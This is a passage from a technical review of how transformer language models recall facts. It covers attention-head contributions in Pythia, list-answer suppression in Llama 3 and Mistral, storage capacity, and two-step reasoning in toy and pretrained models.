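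*Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) gives some support to the idea that attention causes sudden progress in language models. It links abrupt gains in several capabilities to particular attention patterns, which larger models learn faster and more reliably. However, its controlled tests use linear maps and cellular automata, so they can't confirm that attention causes sudden progress in learning facts about people.

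*How Do LLMs Acquire New Knowledge?* (2025) comes closer to factual recall by studying GPT-2 small and other pretrained models as they continue training on new facts. It describes how a model first forms a recall circuit and later improves it. As the circuit forms, the proportions of specialised attention heads change, including those that move information from the subject and those that attend to the relation. These proportions settle in the later phase. *A Review of Developmental Interpretability in Large Language Models* (2025) summarises the result as showing that the middle and deeper layers first learn to extract knowledge from the subject, and the lower layers enrich it later.

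This order broadly matches the biography models, where useful attention patterns also preceded the facts. But GPT-2 small had learned to recall many other facts before it saw the new ones. Its deeper layers may have learned quickly because they could reuse attention heads from pretraining, while a model trained from scratch on biographies has to build them first.

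## Answers built by adding separate contributions in Pythia

As GPT-2 small learns new facts, some of its attention heads come to read the subject and others the relation. In *Summing Up The Facts*, Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda (2023) measured what such heads contribute to the answer in Pythia 2.8B. They concluded that the model adds up several contributions, most of which could not identify the answer alone. This bears on the least certain part of the account of GPT-2 XL and GPT-J, which is how the relation affects extraction. Geva and colleagues found that extraction needs both the subject and the relation, but they did not establish whether the relation determines which attribute the heads extract or only adds its own contribution.

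### Splitting a head's output by source token

Because the residual stream is a running sum, each word's final score is also a sum, apart from a rescaling in the last normalisation step. Multiplying the output of one head or MLP by the output matrix shows how much it adds to each word's score. Researchers call this direct logit attribution, where a logit is a raw score before the model converts scores into probabilities.

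A head's output is itself a weighted sum over the positions it attends to, so Chughtai and colleagues split it further. When head h attends from the final position to position k, it adds this many points to word y:

points(h, k, y) = α(h, k) · u_yᵀ W_h x(k) / s

Here α(h, k) is the attention weight, x(k) the normalised vector at position k, W_h the matrix the head applies to its input, u_y the output vector for y, and s the final rescaling. The subject's part of the head's contribution is the sum of the points from the tokens of "The Colosseum", and the relation's part is the sum of those from "is in the country of".

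The formula covers only direct effects, so it misses anything a head does by changing the input to later layers. It also assigns points to positions rather than to the information they hold, and the vector at "country" may already contain something about the Colosseum by the time a head reads it.

The prompts cover ten relations, with 6 to 15 subjects each, and begin with "Fact:". Chughtai and colleagues report 106 prompts in total, but their subject counts for each relation add up to 93. They kept a prompt if the right answer was among the ten highest-scoring words, and it usually ranked first. For each prompt they also listed other attributes of the subject, such as Rome, and other possible answers to the relation, such as Spain. GPT-4 drafted these lists and the researchers filtered them by hand.

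The second list matters because many experiments can't detect a component that raises the scores for Italy and Spain equally. For example, when Nanda and colleagues studied how the same model recalls athletes' sports, they swapped outputs between athletes but kept the relation the same, so a head that responded only to the relation would have appeared to have no effect.

### Four kinds of contributor

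*Summing Up The Facts* defines a subject head as one that draws more than ten times as many points for the right answer from the subject's tokens as from the relation's, averaged over the prompts for one relation. A relation head does the reverse, and heads in between are classed as mixed. Chughtai and colleagues acknowledge that these boundaries are somewhat arbitrary.

Subject heads extract the same attributes regardless of the relation in the prompt. For example, some still raise the score for "basketball" after "Michael Jordan is from the country of". Most specialise in a category, which can be narrow or odd. Head 17 in layer 22 responds to basketball but to no other sport, while head 9 in layer 21 covers several sports and also produces "fight" for the Colosseum. Head 20 in layer 16, which Nanda and colleagues used to classify athletes by sport, is also a subject head. Applied to the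 last subject token, it gives basketball for Michael Jordan and tennis for Roger Federer.

Relation heads raise the scores of many possible answers. For "The Eiffel Tower is in the country of", the strongest one raises "territory" and "countries" most, followed by names such as England, the Netherlands and France. It raises some countries more than others, but the amounts hardly change with the subject. To test this causally, Chughtai and colleagues swapped the outputs of the five strongest relation heads between prompts about different subjects. For sports, performance did not fall on average. For countries, the probability of the right answer also held up, though its lead over the other subject's answer shrank slightly.

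Mixed heads attend to both the subject and the relation in the prompt. For the Colosseum, head 22 in layer 23 adds 0.96 points to Italy from the subject's tokens and 0.30 from the relation's. Another mixed head, head 8 in layer 26, adds more to Rome (1.21 in total) than to Italy (1.07). For the Taj Mahal, it raises "Paris" more than any other word.

The MLPs at the final position act much like relation heads but boost a wider range of answers. For the Eiffel Tower, their summed output boosts the first tokens of Niger, Burkina Faso and Georgia most. These MLPs do not specifically boost the right answer, which often ranks low. For some relations their output does depend on the subject, but Chughtai and colleagues did not explain why. They also did not study the earlier MLPs that enrich the subject.

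### How the points single out Italy

The scores in this table are illustrative, not measured, and show how the four contributions could combine for the prompt "The Colosseum is in the country of".

| Candidate | Subject heads | Relation heads | Mixed heads | MLPs | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Italy | 2 | 2 | 3 | 1 | 8 |
| Spain | 0 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 5 |
| Rome | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 4 |
| ancient | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

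The subject heads don't distinguish Italy from Rome, the relation heads don't distinguish Italy from Spain, and the MLPs add most to Spain's score. Only Italy's score increases from every source. In the real model, Italy ranks first, followed by Albania, which is the wrong country, and Rome, which fits the subject but isn't a country.

Each point of lead multiplies the ratio between two probabilities by e, or about 2.7, so a lead of 3 points makes Italy about 20 times as probable as Spain. But Italy's probability also depends on all the other countries combined. If a hundred of them were each 3 points behind, Italy's probability would be only about 17 percent. With a lead of 7 points over each, it would be about 92 percent. A relation with many possible answers therefore needs a strong signal from the subject.

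Chughtai and colleagues suggest that training favours this method because several shallow circuits are easier to learn than one precise circuit with more steps. Giving some points to wrong answers also does little harm, as long as the right one finishes well ahead. This is speculation, since they did not study training.

### How much each contributor matters

Over the whole dataset, subject heads supplied 18 percent of the right answer's score, relation heads 24 percent, mixed heads 27 percent and MLPs 30 percent. These figures leave out several components that lower the score, so they show each group's share of the support for the answer, not its net effect.

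The causal evidence comes from ablation. Chughtai and colleagues removed each group's direct contribution to the score but let later layers receive its output as usual, because later components would otherwise partly make up for the missing heads. The table gives the rise in the model's loss for four of the relations.

| Relation | Normal loss | Without subject heads | Without relation heads | Without mixed heads | Without MLPs |
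|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| is in the country of | 0.51 | +250% | +710% | +375% | +207% |
| plays the sport of | 0.68 | +17% | +254% | +346% | +483% |
| is a professor at the university of | 0.62 | +128% | +503% | +79% | +714% |
| has the primary macronutrient of | 1.60 | +191% | +11% | +69% | +189% |

For countries, the typical probability of the right answer falls from about 60 percent to 17 percent without the subject heads and to 2 percent without the relation heads. How much each group matters varies widely by topic. Subject heads hardly matter for sports, presumably because mixed heads also carry the athlete's sport, and relation heads hardly matter for macronutrients.

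The researchers also found all three types of head in GPT-2 XL, GPT-J and Pythia 6.9B, which they examined briefly on prompts about sports and countries. But the main results depend on one model and a small set of well-known facts. Most of the answers are common words, which heads tend to score higher, so the pattern is easier to see than it might be for obscure names.

### Subject information at the relation's tokens

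In Pythia 6.9B, head 6 in layer 26 attends only to the relation, so it counts as a relation head when heads are classified by source token. Yet for "plays the sport of", it extracted basketball when the subject was Michael Jordan and soccer when it was David Beckham. Chughtai and colleagues suspected that an earlier head had copied facts about the athlete to the word "sport", and that head 6 read them from there.

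They tested this by blocking all attention from the relation's tokens to the subject. The head then extracted the same set of sports for every athlete and no longer favoured the right one. This is causal evidence that subject information can reach the answer indirectly, through the relation's tokens. Blocking only attention from the final position to the subject would leave this route open, so the attention knockouts in GPT-2 XL and GPT-J could underestimate how much the subject matters.

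The smaller model shows signs of the same route. Chughtai and colleagues repeated the block for 18 combinations of head and prompt in Pythia 2.8B, leaving only the last relation token with access to the subject. They checked where the right answer ranked among the words raised from the relation's tokens. Its rank worsened in 11 cases, improved in 3 and stayed the same in 4. The average drop was 167 places, mostly because one case fell by 2,860; the average for the others was only 9. For the Colosseum, Italy fell from first to sixteenth in head 22 of layer 23, so some of the points that this head draws from "is in the country of" depend on the Colosseum.

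### A late step from the country to its capital

Two other accounts describe recall as a function applied to the subject. In *Language Models Implement Simple Word2Vec-style Vector Arithmetic*, Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023) gave GPT-2 Medium the capital of Somalia as an example and then asked for the capital of Poland. The logit lens at the final position showed "Poland" as the top word in layers 15 to 18, and in layer 19 the MLP's output changed it to "Warsaw". On average, the subject also rose in the ranking before the answer did in models from GPT-2 small to the 176-billion-parameter BLOOM.

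They then replaced the MLP outputs from layer 18 upwards with the vector that this MLP had added, while the model read a nonsense sequence such as "table mug free China table mug free China table mug free". The model normally continues with "China", but with the inserted vector "Beijing" became the top prediction. Over all countries, the right capital came first in 21 percent of cases, and its typical rank improved from about tenth to third. In 37 percent of cases the insertion had no real effect. The same procedure worked only weakly for capitals in GPT-J.

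It may seem strange that one fixed vector o can lead from Poland to Warsaw and from China to Beijing. But suppose x is the vector at the final position before the change. If one ignores normalisation and later layers, the new score of Beijing is

u_Beijingᵀ(x + o) = u_Beijingᵀx + u_Beijingᵀo

The second term is a fixed vector, the same for every country, so it can raise the scores of capitals in general, but only x can favour Beijing over Warsaw. On this reading, the step that Merullo and colleagues call function application does the same job as the MLPs in Pythia, which raise the scores of many possible answers whatever the subject. The link between China and Beijing must then come from elsewhere, such as the vector for "China" or the head that copied it.

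Lv, Chen and Zhang (2024), in *Interpreting Key Mechanisms of Factual Recall in Transformer-Based Language Models*, looked for that head in GPT-2 small, using 225 prompts of the form "As we all know, the capital of France is". Two heads, in layers 9 and 10, copy the country's name to the final position, and patching confirmed that they matter most for the answer. The layer 9 head also holds some of the facts. Given a country's vector, the right capital is among the five words this head raises most, and for some capitals even the country's plain embedding is enough.

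They approximated the output of the next MLP, in layer 10, as a weighted sum of the heads' outputs plus a vector that is the same for all countries. Within the plane spanned by the output vectors for a country and its capital, this shared vector points almost exactly from the country to the capital, with a cosine of 0.946. A high cosine is easier to reach in a plane than in the full space, so this result is weak evidence about the rest of the vector. Llama 2 7B gave similar results, but in OPT-1.3B the corresponding vector for England pointed towards the word "not" and hardly at all towards "London".

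Lv and colleagues also studied components that lower the right answer's score, the kind left out of the percentages for Pythia. The last layer of GPT-2 small does this by promoting very common words and moving the prediction towards an average word. Counteracting both effects raised the probability of the right capital from 5.5 to 25.9 percent.

In all three accounts, what late MLPs contribute depends more on the relation than on the subject, but the accounts differ on what the heads contribute. In Pythia, subject heads contribute attributes such as Italy and Rome, while in the function account the heads first copy the subject's own name. The layer 9 head in GPT-2 small does some of both, so the two mechanisms can coexist. Merullo and colleagues suggest that heads may copy the plain subject when the model hasn't been able to enrich it earlier.

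The accounts also cover different facts. In GPT-2 Medium, the subject's name did not rise first for relations in which several subjects share an answer, such as a person's nationality or a country's official language. Most facts in T-REx are of this type, as are an athlete's sport and a landmark's country. The function account may therefore apply to only a small share of real facts.

### How far the toy models match

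In the attention-only construction of Nichani and colleagues, the subject adds one point to the score of each of its attributes, and the relation adds one to the score of each of its possible answers. Pythia 2.8B, a pretrained model, similarly adds two partial signals. Its subject heads extract attributes of the subject even when they don't fit the relation in the prompt, while its relation heads work almost independently of the subject. Ablation shows that both usually support the answer.

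The toy model stores facts differently from Pythia. Its subject head has a single matrix that holds every attribute, and it reads a random embedding. In Pythia, the MLPs have already added the athlete's sport to the vector that the subject heads read, and each head extracts only some categories. The toy model also keeps the subject and relation signals separate, while in Pythia the mixed heads combine them and some subject information arrives through the relation's tokens.

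The toy construction fails when two attributes of one subject are both possible answers to the relation, as with a person's native and written languages. Chughtai and colleagues did not test this case. Two of their relations ask for countries, but one is about landmarks and the other about people. The two that ask for cities are likewise about different kinds of subject, landmarks and countries. Simple addition can therefore work throughout their dataset, so the results don't show what Pythia does when addition would fail.

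Relation heads also resemble an early stage of toy-model training, when predictions depend only on the relation and match how often each answer occurs with it. Nobody has checked whether the scores from Pythia's relation heads follow these frequencies. The MLPs' scores seem not to, since their top choices for the Eiffel Tower include Niger and Burkina Faso. A finished model can also boost countries in general without having learned to do so first. Pythia's developers released snapshots from its training, so researchers could test whether its relation heads appear before its subject heads.

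### Where the relation does select

In Pythia 2.8B, the relation narrows down the answer mainly by adding points to words of the right kind. When the prompt asks for a country, both "Rome" and "Spain" get points. Neither would get any if the relation strictly selected the requested attribute, like the MLP in Ravfogel and colleagues' theory, which returns one part of the subject's vector and sets the rest to zero.

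Pythia's highest-ranked wrong answers also differ from the errors of that toy model, which mostly gave another attribute of the right subject. Chughtai and colleagues list such answers for eight prompts, and in seven, a wrong answer of the requested kind ranks above any other listed attribute of the subject. For Stephen Hawking's university, Edinburgh ranks second, while his highest-ranked other attribute is thirty-first. The lists are incomplete and show near misses rather than errors, but they are consistent with the relation giving a strong general boost to answers of the requested kind.

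Some of Pythia's heads extract more from the subject for certain relations. Head 2 in layer 17, for example, attends more to the subject when the prompt asks for a country or city. Chughtai and colleagues found only a handful of such cases, all involving countries, and judged them relatively unimportant.

Other models may rely more on adjusting how they read the subject to suit the relation. *Tracing How Language Models Integrate Temporal Anchors into Factual Recall* (Niwa, Kaneko and Inui, 2026) studied four models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on questions about particular years, such as which club Cristiano Ronaldo played for in 2010. Changing the relation altered which heads attended to the last subject token far more than changing the year did. Removing what the most relation-sensitive heads read from that token showed that these heads causally support the right answer. These models therefore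 make this adjustment, unlike most of Pythia's subject heads.

Popovič and Färber (2026) provide weaker evidence in *Tracing Relational Knowledge Recall in Large Language Models*. They applied the split by source token to Llama 3 and Qwen3 models and trained probes to identify which of five relations a text expressed. The probes were right about 90 percent of the time when given the heads' complete outputs just before the answer, and about 65 percent of the time when given only the part of each output that came from the last subject token. Guessing would be right 20 percent of the time. The heads' outputs from the subject token therefore differ between relations, but the subject itself may explain this, since a film and a politician suggest different relations. Holding the subject fixed while changing the relation, as in the Pythia prompts about Michael Jordan, would rule that out.

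## Questions with more than one right answer

In the prompts for Pythia, as in the toy datasets, the subject and relation completely determine the attribute, down to its tokens. Chughtai and colleagues wrote their own prompts partly to meet this requirement. Ordinary facts depart from this in three ways. A question can have several right answers, such as one asking for cities in the United States. Many subjects can share an answer, as people born in London do. One answer can also fit several relations, since London may be both where a person was born and where they work.

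Nichani and colleagues allow different subjects to share an answer, and Ravfogel and colleagues allow different relations to share one. Neither group allows a question to have several right answers, so the evidence on such questions comes from pretrained models.

### Listing three cities, songs or films

In *Promote, Suppress, Iterate*, Yan and Jia (2025) asked two 32-layer models, Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Mistral-7B-Instruct, to list three cities in a country, three songs by an artist or three films with an actor. They analysed only the lists with three correct answers.

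| Task | Subjects | Correct lists, Llama 3 | Correct lists, Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cities in a country | 168 | 122 (72.6%) | 116 (69.0%) |
| Songs by an artist | 2,077 | 261 (12.6%) | 206 (9.9%) |
| Films with an actor | 8,790 | 1,285 (14.6%) | 965 (11.0%) |

The low scores for songs and films may partly reflect obscure subjects, outdated reference lists and strict marking. For example, "Mission: Impossible" counted as wrong if the reference list had only "Mission: Impossible - Fallout".

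When a model lists several answers to a question, the subject and relation stay the same. A mechanism that used only these would give the same top answer every time, so the model must also use the answers it has already given. It could change what its attention heads read at each step so that they promote only a new answer, or it could promote all the right answers at each step and then lower the scores of those already listed.

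To distinguish these possibilities, Yan and Jia cut off the text just before each answer and applied the logit lens to the attention and MLP outputs at the last position. For example, the text for Ed Sheeran's first song ends with "1." and the next word is "Shape". At every step, they tracked the scores of the subject and all three answers, using the first token of each. They then averaged the results over both models and all three tasks.

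In the middle layers, attention mainly raises the score of the subject's own name. From the middle to the late layers, the MLPs raise the scores of all three answers, including any already listed, by much more than attention does. From layer 28, attention lowers the scores of the listed answers, and the MLPs' contribution to those scores also falls. In the last few layers, attention and the MLPs both raise the answers' scores again, especially for answers not yet listed. The models therefore promote all three answers before suppressing the ones already listed. Yan and Jia describe the first step as promoting all possible answers, but they tracked only the three that the model went on to list, so the result doesn't show what happens to other correct cities.

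### What the subject and the earlier answers contribute

Yan and Jia used causal tracing to confirm that both the subject and the earlier answers matter. They added noise to one or the other, then restored parts of the clean computation. In either case, the best restorations raised the probability of the next answer by at least about 55 percentage points. When the noise was on the subject, the important parts were early MLPs at the subject, middle-layer attention at the last position and late MLPs at the last position.

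Noise on the earlier answers is harder to interpret. It may remove the information that Los Angeles has already been listed, so that the model repeats it, or it may remove information that helps the model recall another city. Yan and Jia used two more specific methods to study how the model uses each group of tokens. The first, called Token Lens, calculates how much a layer's attention to chosen tokens adds to each word's score. This is the split by source token that Chughtai and colleagues used, summed over all the heads in a layer. The second blocks attention from the last position to the chosen tokens in every layer, then measures how the MLP outputs change.

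| Tokens | Effect of attention to them | How the MLPs respond to them |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | raises the subject's name in the middle layers, lowers it from about layer 28 | raise all three answers |
| Earlier answers | lowers those same answers in the last layers | lower those answers from about layer 27, but raise new ones |
| Last token | raises all three answers from layer 28, most of all the one due next | raise the answers more when this attention is blocked |

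The earlier answers therefore lower their own scores and help the model recall new answers, though less than the subject does. Yan and Jia suggest that the model reuses what it computed for the earlier answers. An earlier answer such as "Beijing" may also simply be a further sign that the next word should be a Chinese city. The last row of the table appears to show a backup mechanism, in which the MLPs partly make up for the missing attention.

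Here attention seems to deliver mostly the subject, and late MLPs supply the answers, whereas in the account of GPT-2 XL and GPT-J, attention heads delivered the attribute itself in about 70 percent of predictions. But the logit lens shows only information that the output matrix can decode, so the vector that attention brings from "Ed Sheeran" could already contain his songs in a form that later MLPs convert into words. Yan and Jia acknowledge that they can't tell whether the model is recalling an answer from its weights or amplifying one it has already recalled.

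Tracking only first tokens is also a crude measure for titles. Llama 3's list for Meryl Streep begins with *The Devil Wears Prada* and *The Iron Lady*. Both start with "The", so lowering the score of the answer already given would also lower the score of the next one. City names rarely cause this problem, and attention raises the answers most clearly for cities. The weaker effect for songs and films may therefore be partly due to the measure.

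Yan and Jia also asked whether separate heads promote and suppress. They counted a head as promoting if its score for the subject or any answer was more than one standard deviation above the layer's average, and as suppressing if any of these scores was more than one standard deviation below it. Heads that promoted more often also suppressed more often, which they take as a sign that the two processes may not be independent. However, a head with large outputs would pass both thresholds more often whatever its function.

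Adding noise and blocking attention are causal interventions, but the blocking experiment measured MLP outputs, not whether the model then repeated itself. A more direct test would remove only the negative contributions from layer 28 upwards and count the repeated answers. Ortu and colleagues did something similar in GPT-2 small, where removing the heads that suppress a false word given in the prompt made the model repeat that word more often. This makes it plausible that suppression also affects behaviour here. Yan and Jia also used only one prompt template per model and task, and no lists with mistakes, so their results don't show whether weak suppression causes repetition.

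### Many people born in London

Shared answers matter mainly for how much a model can store. They can reduce the capacity of a d × d matrix W from about d² pairs to about d. The reason is easiest to see with only two outputs. Suppose the matrix has to store whether each person was born in London or Paris. The choice for person x depends on the sign of

(u_London − u_Paris)ᵀ W eₓ

where eₓ is the person's vector and the u's are the vectors for the two cities. Everything to the left of eₓ multiplies out to a single row of d numbers. Only these d numbers affect the choice, however many entries W has, so the matrix can sort only about d people. With M possible outputs, M − 1 such rows matter, and the limit is about M·d until it reaches d².

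In the simple memory that adds up one term per pair, the right output still leads a given wrong one by 1 on average. But if k inputs share each output, the variance calculation by Nichani and colleagues extends to give this lead a variance of about

2k/d + 2N/d²

for N pairs. Sharing multiplies the first term by k. The following example has 400 people and 100 dimensions.

| | 400 birthplaces | 4 birthplaces |
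|---|---|---|
| People per birthplace | 1 | 100 |
| Standard deviation of the lead | 0.32 | 1.4 |
| Chance that a given wrong birthplace scores higher | about 0.1% | about 24% |
| Information to store | about 3,460 bits | 800 bits |

The memory makes far more errors with four birthplaces, even though there is less than a quarter as much information to store.

The attention-only transformer of Nichani and colleagues avoids this problem by dividing the subjects among its heads. Up to logarithmic factors, no head stores more subjects than it has dimensions, so even if all the subjects in one head share an answer, they are too few for the interference to overwhelm the signal.

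In the design with an MLP, the hidden units do this instead, by estimating how well the subject and relation in the prompt match each stored fact. With m hidden units, each estimate has a random error of about 1/√m. Facts with unrelated answers add even less error to an answer's score, because their answer vectors hardly overlap with that answer's vector. But if C facts share an answer, their errors add up in that answer's score to about √(C/m). The proof therefore requires m to be larger than C for the most common answer, again up to logarithmic factors.

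This condition would be hard to meet for real facts. Pythia 2.8B has about 10,000 neurons per layer, and "English" is the right answer to a question about language for far more than 10,000 people. However, the proof shows only that this width is enough for one design, not that every MLP needs it. In the training experiments by Nichani and colleagues, MLP capacity still grew in proportion to m·d when inputs shared outputs, and transformer capacity followed the same trend whether each relation had eight answers or as many answers as subjects.

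Training may find more efficient ways to store shared answers. A model could treat a very common answer as the default and store only the exceptions. It could also give a common answer dedicated components, as suggested by the baseball neuron in Pythia 2.8B, which responds to hundreds of players. Shared answers would also be easy to store in the learned-embedding theory of Ravfogel and colleagues, although the bijections they use give every subject a different answer. Everyone born in London could have the same code in their vector, so the codes would only have to distinguish the possible birthplaces.

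### London as a birthplace and a workplace

When relations share possible answers, as birthplace and workplace do, the difficulty is choosing between facts about the same subject. A model can't do this just by adding points from the subject to points from the relation. In the random data of Ravfogel and colleagues, which has 16 relations, such a model would have to guess among the subject's 16 attributes.

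Ravfogel and colleagues call their task strictly harder than that of Nichani and colleagues for this reason. In their theory, with learned embeddings and separate answer sets, the number of MLP parameters can fall from the order of N, the number of subjects, to the order of log N. With a shared answer set, the width of their MLP also has to grow with the number of relations.

Shared answers can also make it unclear which relation a prompt is about. For example, a prompt might list "Anna, London" and "Ben, Paris" when both people work in the city where they were born. These pairs don't determine whether the answer for a third person should be a birthplace or a workplace. *Fine-Tuning Dynamics of In-Context Factual Recall in Transformers* excludes such cases by assuming that any two pairs of subject and answer fit at most one relation, which isn't always true of real examples.

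### Lists in a toy model

Two parts of the single-answer account also hold when Llama 3 and Mistral list several answers. Attention carries information about the subject to the last position, and the model raises the scores of the subject's attributes there, although MLPs seem to contribute more to this increase than in GPT-2 XL and GPT-J. The single-answer experiments couldn't have shown suppression of earlier answers, because there were none.

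A brief search found no synthetic study that trains a model on questions with several right answers, so it is unknown whether a toy model would learn the same suppression step. The models that Ravfogel and colleagues trained on shared answers can't be used to test this, because each of their single-fact sequences ends after one answer.

The attention-only design of Nichani and colleagues would need little change to produce lists. Their proof that a head can store a set of attributes for each subject doesn't depend on how many of those attributes answer the same question. The vectors only need enough dimensions for the whole set. "France" and "city" would then give two points each to Paris and Toulouse. One more head could read the answers already listed and subtract two points from each. In this hypothetical circuit, the scores after "Paris" would be:

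| Candidate | From the subject | From the relation | From the listed answer | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paris | 1 | 1 | −2 | 0 |
| Toulouse | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Rome | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| France's president | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Ravfogel and colleagues' selector would need more changes, because one part of the subject's vector would have to hold the codes for both Paris and Toulouse. Their proof allows a wrong answer's code to overlap with each right answer's code by up to three quarters, so the wrong code could match the sum of the two right codes better than either right code does. Longer codes with smaller overlaps should prevent this.

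A toy model would have to train on lists for suppressing earlier answers to be useful. If each training example asked for only one French city, the best strategy would be to divide the probability among all the right answers, and nothing would teach the model to avoid repeating one. In a model trained on lists, researchers could remove whatever lowers the score of "Paris" after it has been listed and see whether the model then repeats it. They would also know exactly which answers the model had learned.

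## Two-step questions as a test of toy predictions

Unlike lists of answers, two-step questions have a toy model with a well-mapped circuit, which makes predictions that researchers can check in large models.

A two-step question such as "The mother of the author of this book is" requires the model to recall the author and then the author's mother. If it answers without first writing the author's name, both lookups have to happen in one pass through the layers. Each layer's output goes only to later layers, so the second lookup has to happen in a later layer than the first. In GPT-2 XL and GPT-J, early and middle MLPs supply most facts about a subject, so the model may recall the author too late for those MLPs to supply the mother.

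### How a toy model learns to chain facts

Wang, Yue and colleagues (2024), in *Grokked Transformers are Implicit Reasoners*, generated 2,000 entities with 20 random facts each. A two-step question combines two of these facts. If entity s17 and relation r3 lead to s40, and s40 and r8 lead to s902, the answer to s17 r3 r8 is s902. The researchers trained an 8-layer model on all 40,000 single facts and on many two-step questions, but they left 5 percent of the facts out of the two-step training questions, so the model saw those facts only on their own.

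The model fitted its training data after about 14,000 steps. By then, its accuracy on new two-step questions had never exceeded 9.2 percent, even when both facts had appeared in other two-step questions. After about 50 times as much training, accuracy on these questions was almost perfect. Researchers call such delayed generalisation grokking. It came sooner when training included more two-step questions per fact, while the total amount of data made little difference.

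To trace the circuit, Wang and colleagues used activation patching between questions that differed in one token, such as r3. After grokking, the model worked as follows:

1. The layers up to layer 5 look up the first fact and put the bridge, s40, at the position of r3.
2. At the position of r8, these layers carry r8 forward without using s17 or r3.
3. The layers above layer 5 combine s40 with r8 and look up the second fact.

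When grokking began, the logit lens already showed the bridge at r3, but changing that state had very little effect on the answer. The model was mostly recalling each training question as a whole.

Wang and colleagues explain the later switch by comparing how much each method has to store. With nine two-step questions per fact, memorising everything means storing ten items per fact. Chaining requires at most two, one copy of the fact in the lower layers and another in the upper layers. Training with weight decay, a penalty on large weights, should favour the method that stores less, and stronger weight decay did speed up grokking.

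### Facts that never served as a second step

The model never learned to chain the reserved facts, even after 2 million training steps. Layer 5 held the right bridge and the second relation, so the first lookup worked. According to Wang and colleagues, the second lookup failed because the upper layers store only facts that appeared as second steps in training. When they made the first four layers share weights with the last four, the model slowly learned to chain the reserved facts.

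A second task supports this explanation. The model had to compare two entities on an attribute, such as age, and it succeeded even with reserved facts. Here it could look up both values in the lower layers in parallel, so it didn't need a second copy of the facts.

The original test reserved both facts in a question. In *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) reserved one at a time and found that the model failed only when the second fact was reserved. *How do Transformers Learn Implicit Reasoning?* (2025) removed certain facts from the second step in training but left them in other roles, and the model still could not use them as second steps.

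Zhang and colleagues explain the fault slightly differently. When the model reads a single fact, the lower layers find the answer and the upper layers only convert it into a prediction, so the upper layers never learn to start from the bridge. Training only the upper layers further, with reserved facts presented as internal vectors, substantially improved two-step accuracy. That training would also let the upper layers store the facts, so the improvement fits both explanations. *Examining Two Hop Reasoning Through Information Content Scaling* separately supports the explanation that models need two copies of each fact. It compares how much models of different sizes can learn, and concludes that they need to learn each fact twice unless they write out the intermediate step.

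These toy models learn only to predict the final answer, whereas language models learn to predict every token. *Latent Fact Composition under Next-Token Training* (Zhang and Chen, 2026) studied this difference with a stricter test, in which the bridge had not appeared in any two-step training question. A standard transformer and a looped one, which reuses its layers, answered almost none of these questions. A new design that passes the bridge to the second loop as a token embedding did almost perfectly in two of three variants when trained on answers alone. When it was trained on every token, its accuracy rose and then fell. Sharing layers may therefore not be enough to fix the problem in a language model.

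### Finding the bridge in pretrained models

Yang, Gribovskaya and colleagues (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Latently Perform Multi-Hop Reasoning?*, tested Llama 2 models on 45,595 prompts such as "The mother of the singer of 'Superstition' is". To test the first step, which here is identifying the singer, they changed the prompt, for example by replacing "Thriller" with "Superstition". They then used the logit lens to check whether the score for "Stevie" rose at the end of the song's title. At the best layer, the corresponding score rose in 71 percent of cases for the 7B model and 78 percent for the 70B model, against 50 percent expected by chance.

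For the second step, they changed the vector there slightly to raise the score of "Stevie" and checked whether the model's predictions moved closer to those for "The mother of Stevie Wonder is". This happened in 64 percent of cases for the 7B model and 61 percent for the 70B model, so the second step didn't improve with size. The test is causal, but it measures only the direction of the change, so the change itself could be tiny.

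Both effects occurred together in up to 46 percent of cases for the 7B model. This is about as often as they would if they were unrelated, since their individual rates of 71 and 64 percent would then give an overlap of about 45 percent. Yang and colleagues instead compare the result with a chance rate of 25 percent. The evidence was much stronger for some types of question, such as those asking for the president of the country with a given anthem.

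In *Hopping Too Late*, Biran, Gottesman and colleagues (2024) examined the order in which six Llama and Pythia models carry out the two steps. They used Patchscopes, a method that inserts an internal vector into another prompt so that the model generates a description of it. For "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is", they checked whether the vector at "Imagine" encoded John Lennon and whether the vector at the last token encoded Yoko Ono.

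For questions the models answered correctly, the bridge could be read in 46 to 75 percent of cases and the answer in 71 to 86 percent. In the five smaller models, the bridge first appeared at layer 5 to 9 on average, and the answer at layer 14 to 17. This matches the order in the toy circuit, although the readout alone doesn't show that the models use the bridge. Biran and colleagues suggest that models fail when the bridge appears too late. In four of the six models, the bridge appeared later on questions the models got wrong, but in the other two it appeared slightly earlier.

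### Sending a late state back to an earlier layer

If the lower layers have the facts that the upper layers lack, a second pass through the lower layers should help. Biran and colleagues tested this with back-patching on questions that a model had failed even though it could recall both facts separately. They saved a vector from one layer, ran the same prompt again, and inserted the vector at the same position in an earlier layer.

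| Model | Failed questions | Repaired by back-patching at "Imagine" | Repaired by back-patching at the last token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 351 | 41% | 42% |
| Llama 2 13B | 413 | 32% | 36% |
| Llama 3 8B | 371 | 39% | 47% |
| Llama 3 70B | 595 | 57% | 58% |
| Pythia 6.9B | 202 | 66% | 56% |
| Pythia 12B | 372 | 63% | 62% |

These are best-case figures, because a question counts as repaired if any pair of layers gives the right answer. A 32-layer model has almost 500 such pairs, so some successes may be luck. Back-patching also gives the model more layers to finish its computation. The repairs therefore show that the model often needs another pass, but they don't show that its upper layers lack the fact.

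*Write Facts the Way Models Read Them* (2026) describes a more direct test of timing. It replaces the vector at the end of a description, such as "the country of citizenship of" a named person, with the model's own vector for the right country. In Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-8B, doing this in early to middle layers raised accuracy on the second step from 3–6 percent to 20–26 percent, compared with 22–34 percent when the question named the country. The same replacement in late layers didn't help, which is good causal evidence that the bridge (here, the country) has to be available early enough.

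Changing the bridge can also change the answer. Gemma-3-4B-it answers "Austin" when asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas. *MicroLens* (2026) reports that replacing Texas with California in the vector at "Dallas" makes it answer "Sacramento", and that Lindsey and colleagues found the same effect in Claude 3.5 Haiku. These swaps show that the models use the bridge in this example, but *Layer-Order Inversion* (2026) questions whether pretrained models generally resolve the steps in layer order.

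### What written steps save

Ravfogel and colleagues extended their theory of learned subject vectors to work out how large a transformer has to be to answer questions with k steps. They proved that three designs work for N subjects and R relations. The sizes below leave out constant factors.

| Design | Layers | Dimensions of each vector | MLP width |
|---|---|---|---|
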